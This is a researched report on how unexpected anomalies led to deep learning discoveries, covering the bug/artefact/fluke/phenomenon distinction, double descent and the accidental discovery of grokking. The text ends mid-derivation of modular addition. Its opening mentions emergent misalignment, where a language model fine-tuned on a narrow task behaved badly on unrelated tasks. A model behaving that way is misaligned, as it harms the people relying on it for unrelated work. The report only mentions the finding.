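# Unexpected anomalies that led to discoveries in deep learning research

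## What counts as an anomaly, and the verdicts it can receive

In deep learning, a neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, learns its behaviour from examples. Several well-known findings in the field began with unplanned observations. In grokking, a network that has memorized its training examples starts to do well on new ones long afterwards. In double descent, test error rises and then falls again as models grow. A more recent example is emergent misalignment, where training a language model on one narrow task made it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

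Each discovery in this report began as an anomaly, meaning an observation that conflicts with what the researcher expected and has not yet been explained. A graph that looks wrong because of a typing error is also an anomaly, and at first it may look the same as one that leads to a discovery.

### Training, and the curves a researcher expects

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system into four parts. The architecture is a mathematical function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers, of which a large model has billions. The data are pairs of inputs and wanted outputs. The task is a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from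 the wanted ones. The learning rule is gradient descent, which starts from random parameters and changes them again and again by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased, so subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, with a single parameter and the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, the gradient at $\theta=0$ is $-6$, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 0.6, then to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Real training does this for all the parameters at once, usually with a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples.

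A large enough network can reach a low loss by memorizing its examples, which is of little use. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure generalization by the network's performance on this test set. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, the network is overfitting, meaning it is learning patterns in its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. The usual remedy is early stopping, which ends training near the point where the loss on held-out examples is lowest. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, and a single number, the seed, fixes both. Much current work fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset.

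In a normal run, the training loss typically drops steeply and then more and more slowly, while the test loss stays a little above it, flattens, and may then rise. The expected pattern for model size is similar. The chapter *Practical Methodology* in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* treats test error as training error plus a gap. Giving the network more capacity (roughly, a wider range of functions it can fit) lowers the training error but tends to widen the gap, so the researcher looks for the best balance between the two.

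A result is an anomaly only relative to someone's picture of what is normal, and people have different pictures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much experience it takes to form a good one. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size and the same code and settings. The fifty runs mostly agreed. In all but the largest size, accuracy fell for a while between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of a 143,000-step run. A newcomer might take that dip for a fault, but specialists already knew it in small models and called it saturation. At the largest size, two of the ten seeds ended with accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average, and the same two runs had sudden spikes in the loss. Someone who had trained only one of those two would have had a wrong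 idea of what is normal for that model.

Yaqub (2016) argues in *Serendipity* that, in accidental discovery generally, an odd event is mere chance unless it contrasts with what theory leads people to expect.

### One jump, four verdicts

Suppose a researcher is training a network to tell two species of gull apart. Her test set has 1,000 photographs, and for days the network has classified 71% of them correctly. One morning she sees in the log that accuracy rose to 93% overnight, with the whole increase between two evaluations at about 2 a.m.

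The jump could come from a bug, an error that makes the program do something other than what she believes it does. Perhaps the cluster restarted her job at two, and after the restart the evaluation code loaded training photographs instead of test photographs. This verdict is right only if the error exists and caused the jump. Most research code contains some error, so she can't conclude that the one she found is responsible until she has fixed it and seen the accuracy go back to 71%.

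The jump could also be an artefact, meaning that the program did what she believes it did, but the data or the way she measured caused the jump, not the network. Suppose a new batch of training photographs, scraped from the web, arrived at two o'clock and included most of her test set. With this contamination, the 93% is still a correct count of correct answers, but it no longer measures generalization. The way accuracy is measured can also produce a jump. Accuracy counts a photograph as right when the right species gets more than half of the probability. If several hundred of the test photographs are frames of the same few birds, the probability can rise from 0.48 to 0.52 on all of them together, and hundreds of answers change from wrong to right in one evaluation although the network has barely changed. To call the jump an artefact, she would need to see it vanish with newly taken photographs,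 or shrink to a gentle slope when she plots the probability itself.

Whether a problem counts as a bug or an artefact depends on what the researcher believed. If she had written a filter to remove duplicate photographs and the filter failed, the same contaminated data would count as a bug. The distinction is still useful because reading the code carefully can expose a failed filter but not a problem that nobody wrote code for.

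A fluke is a chance result that does not recur when she repeats the experiment. Chance in the choice of test photographs is unlikely to explain the jump. With 1,000 independent photographs and a true accuracy of 71%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the jump is fifteen times that. (The calculation fails if the photographs are frames of the same few birds, because they are then not independent.) It also does not rule out chance in the training, which she can check only by training with more seeds. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) gives a real example. It tests a technique in which a language model trains first on artificial strings of nested brackets and only then on a human language, and it ran each setup three times. In some setups the brackets helped in one run and did harm in another. A small model that went on to learn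 Czech was among the least stable, so a single run of that setup could have supported a paper claiming either that the brackets help or that they do harm.

It can also be too hasty to call an anomaly a fluke. If one seed in twenty produces a jump, and other people find about the same rate when they repeat the experiment, then the rate is repeatable even though no single jump is predictable. The loss spikes in two of the Pythia runs may be an example.

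The remaining verdict is phenomenon, an effect that recurs under stated conditions and does not depend on one code base, dataset or measure. In the gull example, the jump would have to recur with other seeds, in someone else's program, on photographs of other subjects, and in the loss as well as the accuracy. The researcher would also have to be able to say when to expect it, for instance only with small training sets. She would not have to know its mechanism, which is the process inside the network that produces the jump. Finding the mechanism is further work that may take years.

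### Data and phenomena

This use of "phenomenon" is close to an existing one in the philosophy of science. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) argued that scientific theories generally do not explain what scientists observe. Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter infers it from many thermometer readings, which scatter. Under certain assumptions about the errors, their mean is a good estimate of the true value, which is about 327 degrees Celsius. The readings are data, and the fact that lead melts at 327 degrees is a phenomenon, which a theory of molecular structure might explain. No theory will explain why one reading was a fraction of a degree too high, since that depended on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed a change of colour.

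Bogen and Woodward distinguish data, which are peculiar to the setting that produced them, from phenomena, which have stable features that quite different procedures can detect. Their example from physics is the weak neutral current, a kind of particle interaction. The evidence at CERN was roughly 100 bubble-chamber photographs out of some 290,000. The evidence at a second laboratory was 8 records out of about 330 in a crucial run, from electronic detectors that produced no such photographs. They say people will suspect an artefact if an effect shows up in only one specialized body of data or changes greatly with the method of detection. The 93% in the gull researcher's log is a datum. One log file is weak evidence for a claim about a phenomenon, such as "Networks of this kind improve suddenly."

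Bogen and Woodward also argue that researchers can judge whether data are reliable without explaining them, as long as the data are replicable and the experimenter controls for anything else that could have produced similar data. This is why researchers can establish an effect in neural networks well before they understand it. Bogen and Woodward count phenomena in physics that occur only inside accelerators, so an effect confined to small, specially built training runs can still count, though it may be unimportant. Philosophers have disputed the distinction between data and phenomena, and Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated it and defended it against several criticisms.

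The comparison with lead doesn't hold for bugs. Bogen and Woodward say that the mean of the readings is a good estimate only if there is no systematic error, and a bug is a systematic error. It will usually recur each time the code is run, so repeating the experiment on the same code can rule out a fluke but not a bug.

### Why the verdict is hard to reach in deep learning

Many programming errors stop the program and do little harm to science. A silent bug raises no error message and shows only in the results, if at all. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. The system found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training.

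One of their examples shows that a falling loss is weak evidence that training is working correctly. A loading routine swapped the rows and columns of certain weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so the swapped versions still fitted and raised no error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives. A model that gave equal probability to every word or word-piece in a vocabulary of 200,000 would have a loss of only about 12.2, so the damaged model started out worse than random guessing. Yet the loss fell as training went on, and the run passed the stability checks, which did not look at the loss value. The 17.08 was visible, but it was an anomaly only to someone who knew roughly what the loss should have been. In another case, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a training step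 should have changed stayed the same, because the number format was too coarse for very small changes.

A researcher can inherit such errors from a software library. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) documents 77 reproducible ones in TensorFlow, a widely used library. *TTrace* (2025) reports three new ones in what were then the latest stable releases of two NVIDIA training libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. These counts come from deliberate searches for bugs, so they show that widely used libraries can contain such errors, but not how likely any particular strange result is to be a bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that what counts as correct output varies with the operation, the input and the context, and that no single criterion catches every case.

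Networks can also partly compensate for errors in their own code. *Practical Methodology* gives an example involving biases, which a layer adds after multiplying its inputs by weights. Suppose a programmer leaves the gradient out of the bias update and writes $b \leftarrow b - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The biases then decrease at every step, whatever the data are. But gradient descent still adjusts the weights correctly, and depending on the inputs, the weights may shift to offset the falling biases. The network then performs somewhat worse than it should, with no other sign of trouble. Mediocre results are common, so such a bug can be harder to notice than one in most other software, where a broken part tends to produce a broken result.

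A precise theory would make anomalies easier to notice. A chemist who measured the melting point of lead as 400 degrees would suspect the apparatus, but a 5% test error on a new classification task, the textbook's example, could be the best the method can do or the result of a bug. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that present understanding "remains primitive" and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They make a partial exception for simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of data. Where such a law holds, a departure from it is informative, but these laws cover very few of the questions researchers ask about a training curve.

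Simon and colleagues stress, however, that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run, and can repeat the run with one thing changed. Few sciences allow that. In their view the obstacle is the complexity of training, and the practical limit is often money. Because of the cost of computing, Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, far fewer than in the models companies sell.

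### How accidental, and how real

Whether someone found a surprising result by accident is a separate question from whether the effect is real, though people often confuse the two. Finding out how the result was discovered takes dated messages, logs and people's recollections. That history is nearly irrelevant to whether the effect is real, which has to be tested with experiments.

Whether a result was unexpected and whether it is real are separate questions, as examples from physics show. In 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another man's experiments when he noticed a glow he could not explain. It led him to discover X-rays, which are real. In the early twentieth century, French physicists reported N-rays, which do not exist. Bogen and Woodward attribute this error partly to national feeling and partly to the discovery of other new kinds of radiation, which had prepared people to believe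 in one more. The Higgs boson is real, but physicists had predicted it and built a search around the prediction.

Even a bug can lead to a phenomenon. Yaqub recounts how the engineer Greatbatch was building a device to record heartbeats when he picked up the wrong resistor and made a device that simulated them instead, which became the pacemaker. Suppose the gull researcher finds that a misplaced decimal point made her learning rate ten times too high, and the jump goes away when she corrects it. Her run was a mistake, but if she now sets the higher rate on purpose and the jump returns, in other people's programs as well as her own, then the effect is real and she has learned the conditions under which it occurs.

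The sociologist Robert Merton remarked in his private notes on serendipity that accidents come in degrees. The philosopher Telmo Pievani, in an interview with the Swiss research magazine Horizons, also grades cases by how much chance they involve, with patient detective work involving the least. Three degrees are enough for deep learning.

The most accidental kind of anomaly comes from a run that nobody meant to make. A close parallel in medicine is Barry Marshall's attempt to grow bacteria from the human stomach. He took them for a genus that grows in two days, so the laboratory threw out any plate that was still bare after 48 hours, and for months nothing grew. Then some plates stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and he came back to a thriving culture. His expectation about the growth time had led the laboratory to stop too early to see the result. Early stopping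 can hide a result in a training run in the same way, and people usually tell the story of grokking much like this. Merton thought that many tales of lucky discovery were exaggerated or simply legend, and he wrote himself reminders to check them, but he was never able to settle most of them. Yaqub, who drew 118 examples largely from Merton's archive, required only that they be plausible. His examples also include only accidents that led to discoveries, so they can't show how many odd results did not.

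A side measurement in another project is a less accidental source of anomalies. Researchers plan both the experiment and the measurement, but the important result concerns a question nobody was asking. Charles Richet was looking for the threshold doses of various poisons when he found that a toxic substance could make an animal more sensitive to that same substance, which opened up the study of allergy. The discovery of emergent misalignment began in roughly this way.

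The least accidental case is a known oddity that someone decides to study. Luck has little to do with the observation, which may have appeared in published graphs for years before anyone decided it needed explaining. For double descent, that decision came decades after the first graph.

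## Double descent: an effect seen for decades before it was recognized

Statistics textbooks teach that test error falls as a model grows, then rises once the model is too large for its data and overfits, so a graph of test error against model size is U-shaped. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

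The same authors coined the name double descent for what can happen further to the right on that graph. Test error climbs to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls a second time as the model grows. Sometimes it ends up below the bottom of the U.

### The peak in linear regression

Double descent doesn't need a neural network. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived it exactly for linear regression. Suppose that a number $y$, such as the price of a house relative to the average, depends on $D$ features of the house plus some noise:

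$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j\beta_j + \sigma\epsilon.$$

The features $x_j$ and the noise $\epsilon$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A researcher has $n$ examples and fits coefficients for $p$ of the features. If $p$ is smaller than $n$, she uses ordinary least squares, which has one solution. If $p$ is larger than $n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training prices exactly, including the noise, so she needs a rule for choosing one. The minimum-norm rule picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same set even when the rule isn't imposed explicitly, which is one reason people who study neural networks care about this case.

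The noise in the training data adds the following amount to the expected squared test error, in units of the noise variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\quad\text{for } p\le n-2, \qquad\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\quad\text{for } p\ge n+2.$$

At the three sizes in between, the expected error is infinite. With 100 examples the formula gives these values:

| Features $p$ | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
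| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

As far as noise goes, a model with a thousand features does no more harm than a model with ten.

A single training example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose its $y$ is 1, all of it noise, and the model has one feature, whose value happens to be 0.01. To fit the example exactly, the model needs a coefficient of 100. It then predicts 100 for a new example with a feature value of 1, when the right answer is 0. If the model instead has 100 features, most with values around 1 in size, it can fit the training example with coefficients of about 0.01 each. On a new example, these small contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the expected squared error is 1/98.

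With 100 examples and 100 features, exactly one set of coefficients again fits every example. Some combination of the features will hardly vary across the 100 examples, like the feature with the value 0.01, and fitting the noise along that combination takes enormous coefficients. A model with 50 features can't fit all the noise and averages much of it out, while a model with 1,000 features fits all of it but spreads it over many small coefficients.

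Noise is only part of the test error, however. Above the threshold, the full formula is

$$\|\beta_T\|^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)+\left(\|\beta_{T^c}\|^2+\sigma^2\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{p-n-1}\right),$$

where $\|\beta_T\|^2$ measures the signal in the features that the model uses and $\|\beta_{T^c}\|^2$ the signal in those that the researcher left out. The left-out signal stands next to $\sigma^2$, so it acts as additional noise, and the error can peak even if every price in the data is accurate. *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* derives the same two sources of the peak in a related linear model.

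The first term is a bias that exists only above the threshold. The $n$ examples span only $n$ of the $p$ directions, and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the others. On average it recovers a share $n/p$ of the signal. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, it misses 90% of the signal, although the noise adds almost no error. So whether the largest model is the best depends on how much new signal the extra features bring.

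Belkin, Hsu and Xu plot a case with 40 examples and 100 available features, in which the total signal is 1, the noise variance is 0.04 and the researcher picks features at random. Their formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20, 26 with 38, 3.0 with 50 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, although 0.60 of its 0.67 is bias. The error rises from the start, so there is no U on the left of the curve. If the researcher knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, the best model here has no more features than examples, as textbooks would predict. They also cite a result by Hastie and others that double descent disappears if the researcher penalizes large coefficients by the best amount. The balance between signal and noise also matters in trained networks. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* reports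 that, after long training, larger networks did better than smaller ones when the labels contained little noise, but worse when they contained a lot.

Breiman and Freedman had studied the same Gaussian model in 1983, but only for $p$ up to $n$, so they missed the second descent, which occurs when $p$ exceeds $n$.

### Thirty years of sightings

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the effect back to 1989, when Vallet and two co-authors trained linear classifiers with the minimum-norm rule on artificial data. Their graphs fix the number of features and show the error peaking as the number of examples grows. The same peak appears when the number of examples is fixed and the number of features grows, because the effect depends on the ratio of the two. A year later, Opper and colleagues proved in a physics journal that in certain settings the error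 falls as soon as this ratio moves away from 1.

In 2000, Robert Duin published curves for real-world data plotted against the number of features, and Loog and colleagues invite readers to compare them with the curves in Belkin's paper. Duin and Marina Skurichina had already shown in 1998 that adding random numbers as extra features could improve a classifier at the peak. This follows from the formula, because extra features move the model away from the threshold. Researchers in this tradition called the effect the peaking phenomenon.

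Belkin and colleagues cited work on neural networks from 1997 onwards, but a passage in their paper headed "Historical absence" suggests that people had overlooked the effect. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models almost always regularized them, by penalizing large coefficients or otherwise smoothing the fit, which flattens the peak. In neural networks the peak is narrow, so a researcher who tries only a handful of sizes can miss it and conclude that larger networks are simply better. Early stopping also hides the peak.

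Loog and colleagues replied that nobody had overlooked it. They were right about the peak, and an October 2020 revision of Belkin, Hsu and Xu's article lists papers from 1989 on in which the curve appears. But the revision describes Loog's letter as a prehistory "that focuses on the curious peak", and the published *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020) is subtitled *Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon*. Loog and colleagues also say that Belkin's findings go significantly beyond the linear case, since they include two-layer networks and random forests.

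The reasons in "Historical absence" explain why most people never saw the peak, but not why those who did had so little influence outside their own fields. This is probably partly because the early work concerned one linear method, and its users had remedies. Vallet's group had already shown that regularization helps, and the linear support vector machine, a rival method, had no peak in Duin's experiments. A peak that users could avoid gave little reason to revise the textbooks. Also, few people then had any use for a model far to the right of the threshold, but by 2018 practitioners were using such models every day. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* similarly credits physicists with observing the behaviour in the 1990s and later work with recognizing its significance for modern machine learning.

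### What Belkin's group was looking for

Belkin's paper came from a deliberate search, not a chance result, and it began with a contradiction already well known in the field. In theory, a model with zero training error should do badly on new data, but practitioners routinely trained large networks to zero training error and got good results. Other researchers had shown that networks can fit even random labels. Three of the paper's four authors had found that kernel machines, a simpler kind of model, could fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The group varied model size across the threshold to look for one curve that would include both the textbook U and the modern practice. It is harder to tell whether the peak surprised Vallet's group, which was studying a learning rule for Boolean functions in 1989.

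Their clearest experiment used random Fourier features, which amount to a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training it is linear regression on random features. They trained it on 10,000 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. As the number of features grew, the test error followed a U and then shot up at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. The size of the coefficients peaked at the 10,000-feature threshold and then shrank, as the linear theory requires. In a small illustration with 10 data points, the scaled norm of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

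They also trained ordinary two-layer networks on 4,000 images of digits. Each image has ten outputs to fit, one per digit, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or only about 50 hidden units in their design. The effect is rare with large datasets because the threshold is much higher. ImageNet has roughly a million photographs and a thousand classes, so a network might need a billion parameters to reach it, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time.

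### Double descent in larger networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether the effect also occurs in networks used in practice. They trained three families: ResNet18, a common image network, at many widths up to the standard one; simpler five-layer image networks; and transformers, the design behind today's language models, trained to translate. The ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, for 4,000 passes through the data. In many runs they added label noise by giving a fixed share of the training photographs a random wrong label. With 15% noise on CIFAR-10, the ResNets' test error fell as the networks got wider, rose to a peak near the threshold, and then fell again.

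Nakkiran and colleagues' main idea was to measure the complexity of the whole training procedure instead of counting parameters. They defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which the procedure still reaches a training error of roughly zero. It grows with both network size and training time. They conjectured that increasing this complexity lowers the test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may lower or raise the error when the two are close. They admit that they can't define "well below" exactly and don't fully understand how wide the critical range between the two regimes is, so the conjecture is hard to refute.

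It did lead to a new prediction about training time. If longer training raises complexity, one large network should pass through the peak as it trains. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again over the following epochs (passes through the data). The test error of medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end of training, followed the ordinary U, so early stopping was the right choice for them. Luck played some part in this work. Nakkiran and colleagues thank Christopher Olah for suggesting that they plot test error against both model size and training time, and say the plot led them to investigate the second descent in time.

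More training data usually lowers the error, but it also raises the size a model needs to fit every example, so it can move a model that was past the threshold back towards the peak. For some sizes of translation model, going from 4,000 training sentences to 18,000 raised the test loss. For some of the image networks, four times as much data gave no improvement.

The size of the peak depends heavily on label noise. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the ResNets had only a plateau where the noisy runs had a peak. A peak over model size still appeared with clean labels on CIFAR-100, in translation, and for the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with one choice of optimizer and no data augmentation (cropped or mirrored copies of the photographs). The second descent over training time did not appear in any of the clean-label settings listed for it. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports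 a somewhat different result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with double descent appearing without added noise as well as with 10% and 20% noise. As in the earlier experiments, the peak grew with noise and moved towards larger models.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that wrong labels are not the real cause but a stand-in for anything in the data that the model cannot represent well. This would fit the linear formula, where left-out features act exactly like noise. They explain that a network at the threshold has effectively one way to fit the data, so any noise distorts the fit badly, while a larger network has many exact fits and training finds a good one. They found that averaging several networks helped most near the threshold, as one would expect if each is distorted in its own way, but they call the mechanism in deep networks an open question. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) warn against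 applying the linear case to neural networks too quickly. They say that researchers often treat the two peaks as the same, although the peak comes where the number of examples equals the number of inputs in linear regression, and where it is close to the number of parameters in neural networks.

The group's blog post, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019), shows a degree-1,000 polynomial that passes through every training point yet stays close to the true curve, and notes that this is "not a novel observation". Many readers still came away thinking the effect was newer than it was. Evan Hubinger's post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* (2019), which introduced the result to many AI safety researchers, says that Belkin's group first discovered the effect.

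### Whether the axis makes the curve

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examined what the horizontal axis measured in Belkin's experiments with methods other than deep learning. Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions until each ends up in a leaf. Its size is measured by the number of leaves, which can't exceed the number of training examples. To extend the curve past that limit, Belkin's group averaged the predictions of more and more full-grown trees. They said so openly, but the horizontal axis of their graph therefore measures the size of one tree in the left half and the number of trees in the right half.

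Curth and colleagues varied the size of the trees and the number of trees separately. As the trees grew, with their number fixed, the error followed a U or levelled off. Adding more trees of a fixed size only lowered the error. They could move the peak or remove it by changing the point at which they switched from larger trees to more trees. They found the same pattern in boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For these methods, "double descent" looks like an artefact of joining two ordinary curves.

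Double descent is harder to dismiss in linear regression, because the method stays the same throughout. Curth and colleagues prove that, once there are more features than examples, the minimum-norm rule is equivalent to compressing the features into $n$ new ones without using the labels, then running ordinary least squares on those $n$. So past the threshold the number of fitted coefficients stops growing, and extra features only improve the compression. By controlling the two steps separately, they could move the peak away from $p=n$ or produce several peaks. They also define an effective number of parameters for predictions on new examples, which does not increase past the threshold. When they plot the error against this number, the curve folds back into roughly a U shape.

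Curth and colleagues give a good explanation of the mechanism behind the linear curve, but double descent is still a real phenomenon in the linear case. A researcher who keeps adding features to a minimum-norm regression will see her test error rise sharply near $p=n$ and then fall again, even if she later plots it against a different quantity. Curth and colleagues limit their claim to methods other than deep learning, so it doesn't cover Nakkiran's networks.

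*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) answers them with a different measure, under which double descent remains for random Fourier features and even for random forests. It points out that some measures exclude a second descent by construction, so not finding one with those measures isn't evidence against double descent. The paper is more doubtful about Belkin's two-layer networks. Below the threshold, Belkin's group started each network from the weights of a smaller trained one, and above it they started from random weights. The second descent begins exactly where they made this change, so it may be an artefact. Belkin's appendix partly answers this concern with an MNIST experiment that used random starting weights throughout. The results scatter much more, but Belkin's group says double descent is still clearly visible.

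### Where the effect matters

Double descent makes little practical difference to most people who train large networks. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it often disappears with optimal early stopping, and they found only one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists "practical irrelevance" among double descent's features and notes that it is generally absent from the large studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. Belkin's ImageNet arithmetic probably explains part of this absence, since language models usually train on far more words than they have parameters. The 2025 paper still credits double descent research with prompting several methods that are useful elsewhere.

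*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent is not unique to deep learning. It traces the effect to Opper's work three decades earlier and plots the same shape for a ResNet-18 and a linear model. It also argues that in the second descent, a larger model can fit the data equally well yet be more compressible, and therefore simpler in a way that parameter count does not measure. Curth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about parameter counts using a different approach.

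Recent theory has narrowed the conditions under which double descent occurs. *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) finds that the peak typically appears only when there is almost no regularization. In its experiments, random projections of the data produced a clear peak near the threshold, but a linear echo-state network, a simple model with a memory of past inputs, had none. The network's memory of old inputs fades so fast that it has far fewer useful features than its size suggests. The general question is still open for deep networks, and according to *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), nobody has shown that any existing framework explains double descent in full generality. There is also little evidence from outside the standard datasets. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025), which tests for the effect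 in predicting drug resistance from tuberculosis genomes, calls its presence in real biological data unexplored.

The peak can cause serious problems where data are scarce and the method is close to plain linear regression. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, study how to reconstruct a whole map, such as sea surface temperature, from past records and a few sensors. The reconstruction error can peak dramatically, depending on the algorithm, the noise and the position of the sensors. Engineers can't simply install enough sensors to get well past the peak, because the purpose is to manage with few.

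## Grokking: from a forgotten training run to a known mechanism

OpenAI researchers found grokking only because someone let a training run go on far too long. They weren't looking for it, whereas Belkin's group had set out to find double descent. The two published accounts of the grokking discovery differ slightly.

### Two accounts of the discovery

One version of the story comes from a talk that Alethea Power, who led the team, gave in San Francisco in September 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team was training a small network to add, but the network had memorized its examples and was getting new sums wrong. Power said the team "got lucky" because the colleague training the network had forgotten to stop the run before going on vacation. Automatic tests later showed the rest of the team that the network had begun to get unseen sums right.

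The other version is in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). In it, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model has to see before it can add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and when they came back the models could add. This version has two people and several experiments, and it doesn't mention a vacation.

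In both versions, an experiment on simple arithmetic ran much longer than anyone intended, and the result surprised the people who had started it. Both versions could be true, since one of the pair may have been the colleague on vacation. But neither article cites a log or a dated message, or gives the run's exact length or settings. The year is also uncertain. The magazine's "two years ago" points to 2022, but the paper came out in January of that year, and the *‘grokking (NN)’ directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists a version from 2021. The paper's main text presents a planned study of generalization and doesn't mention an accident.

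Only the length of the run was accidental. The team had chosen the task, held some sums out of training, and automated the tests that revealed the change.

### What the OpenAI team measured

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (two layers, about 400,000 parameters) to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition. Most of the tables used arithmetic modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so that 96 + 2 = 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

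Their main example is division, where $x/y$ means the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. They trained the network on half of the table, about 4,650 equations, and tested it on the other half. It fitted the training set almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. At 100,000 steps it had barely begun to generalize, and it took nearly a million steps to do as well on the test set as on the training set. Someone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have recorded a failure. The team took the name grokking from a verb the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with the thing observed.

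The delay is longest when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, training and test accuracy rise closer together. In a task about permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make generalization take five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed.

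The team also tried several forms of regularization. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, was the most effective. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. But some networks generalized without it, and the team turned it off for the division experiment to emphasize how late generalization can begin. That choice complicates several later explanations that depend on weight decay.

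The forgotten run was probably lucky in its settings as well as its length. Power and colleagues found that networks generalized only when the learning rate was within a fairly narrow range, about a factor of ten wide. For some operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$, no network generalized within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. If the forgotten run had used one of those operations, the network probably wouldn't have generalized even with the extra days of training.

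### Addition on a circle

Power's team plotted the weights of networks that had learned modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle, but did not work out what the networks were computing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for a simpler network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these pairs quickly and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 epochs.

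The network turns each number into an angle. The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where a full circle has seven steps of $w = 2\pi/7$, or about 51.4 degrees. So 3 becomes 154.3 degrees and 5 becomes 257.1 degrees. They add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. This is the right answer, because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

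The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. To add $a$ and $b$, it combines them with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

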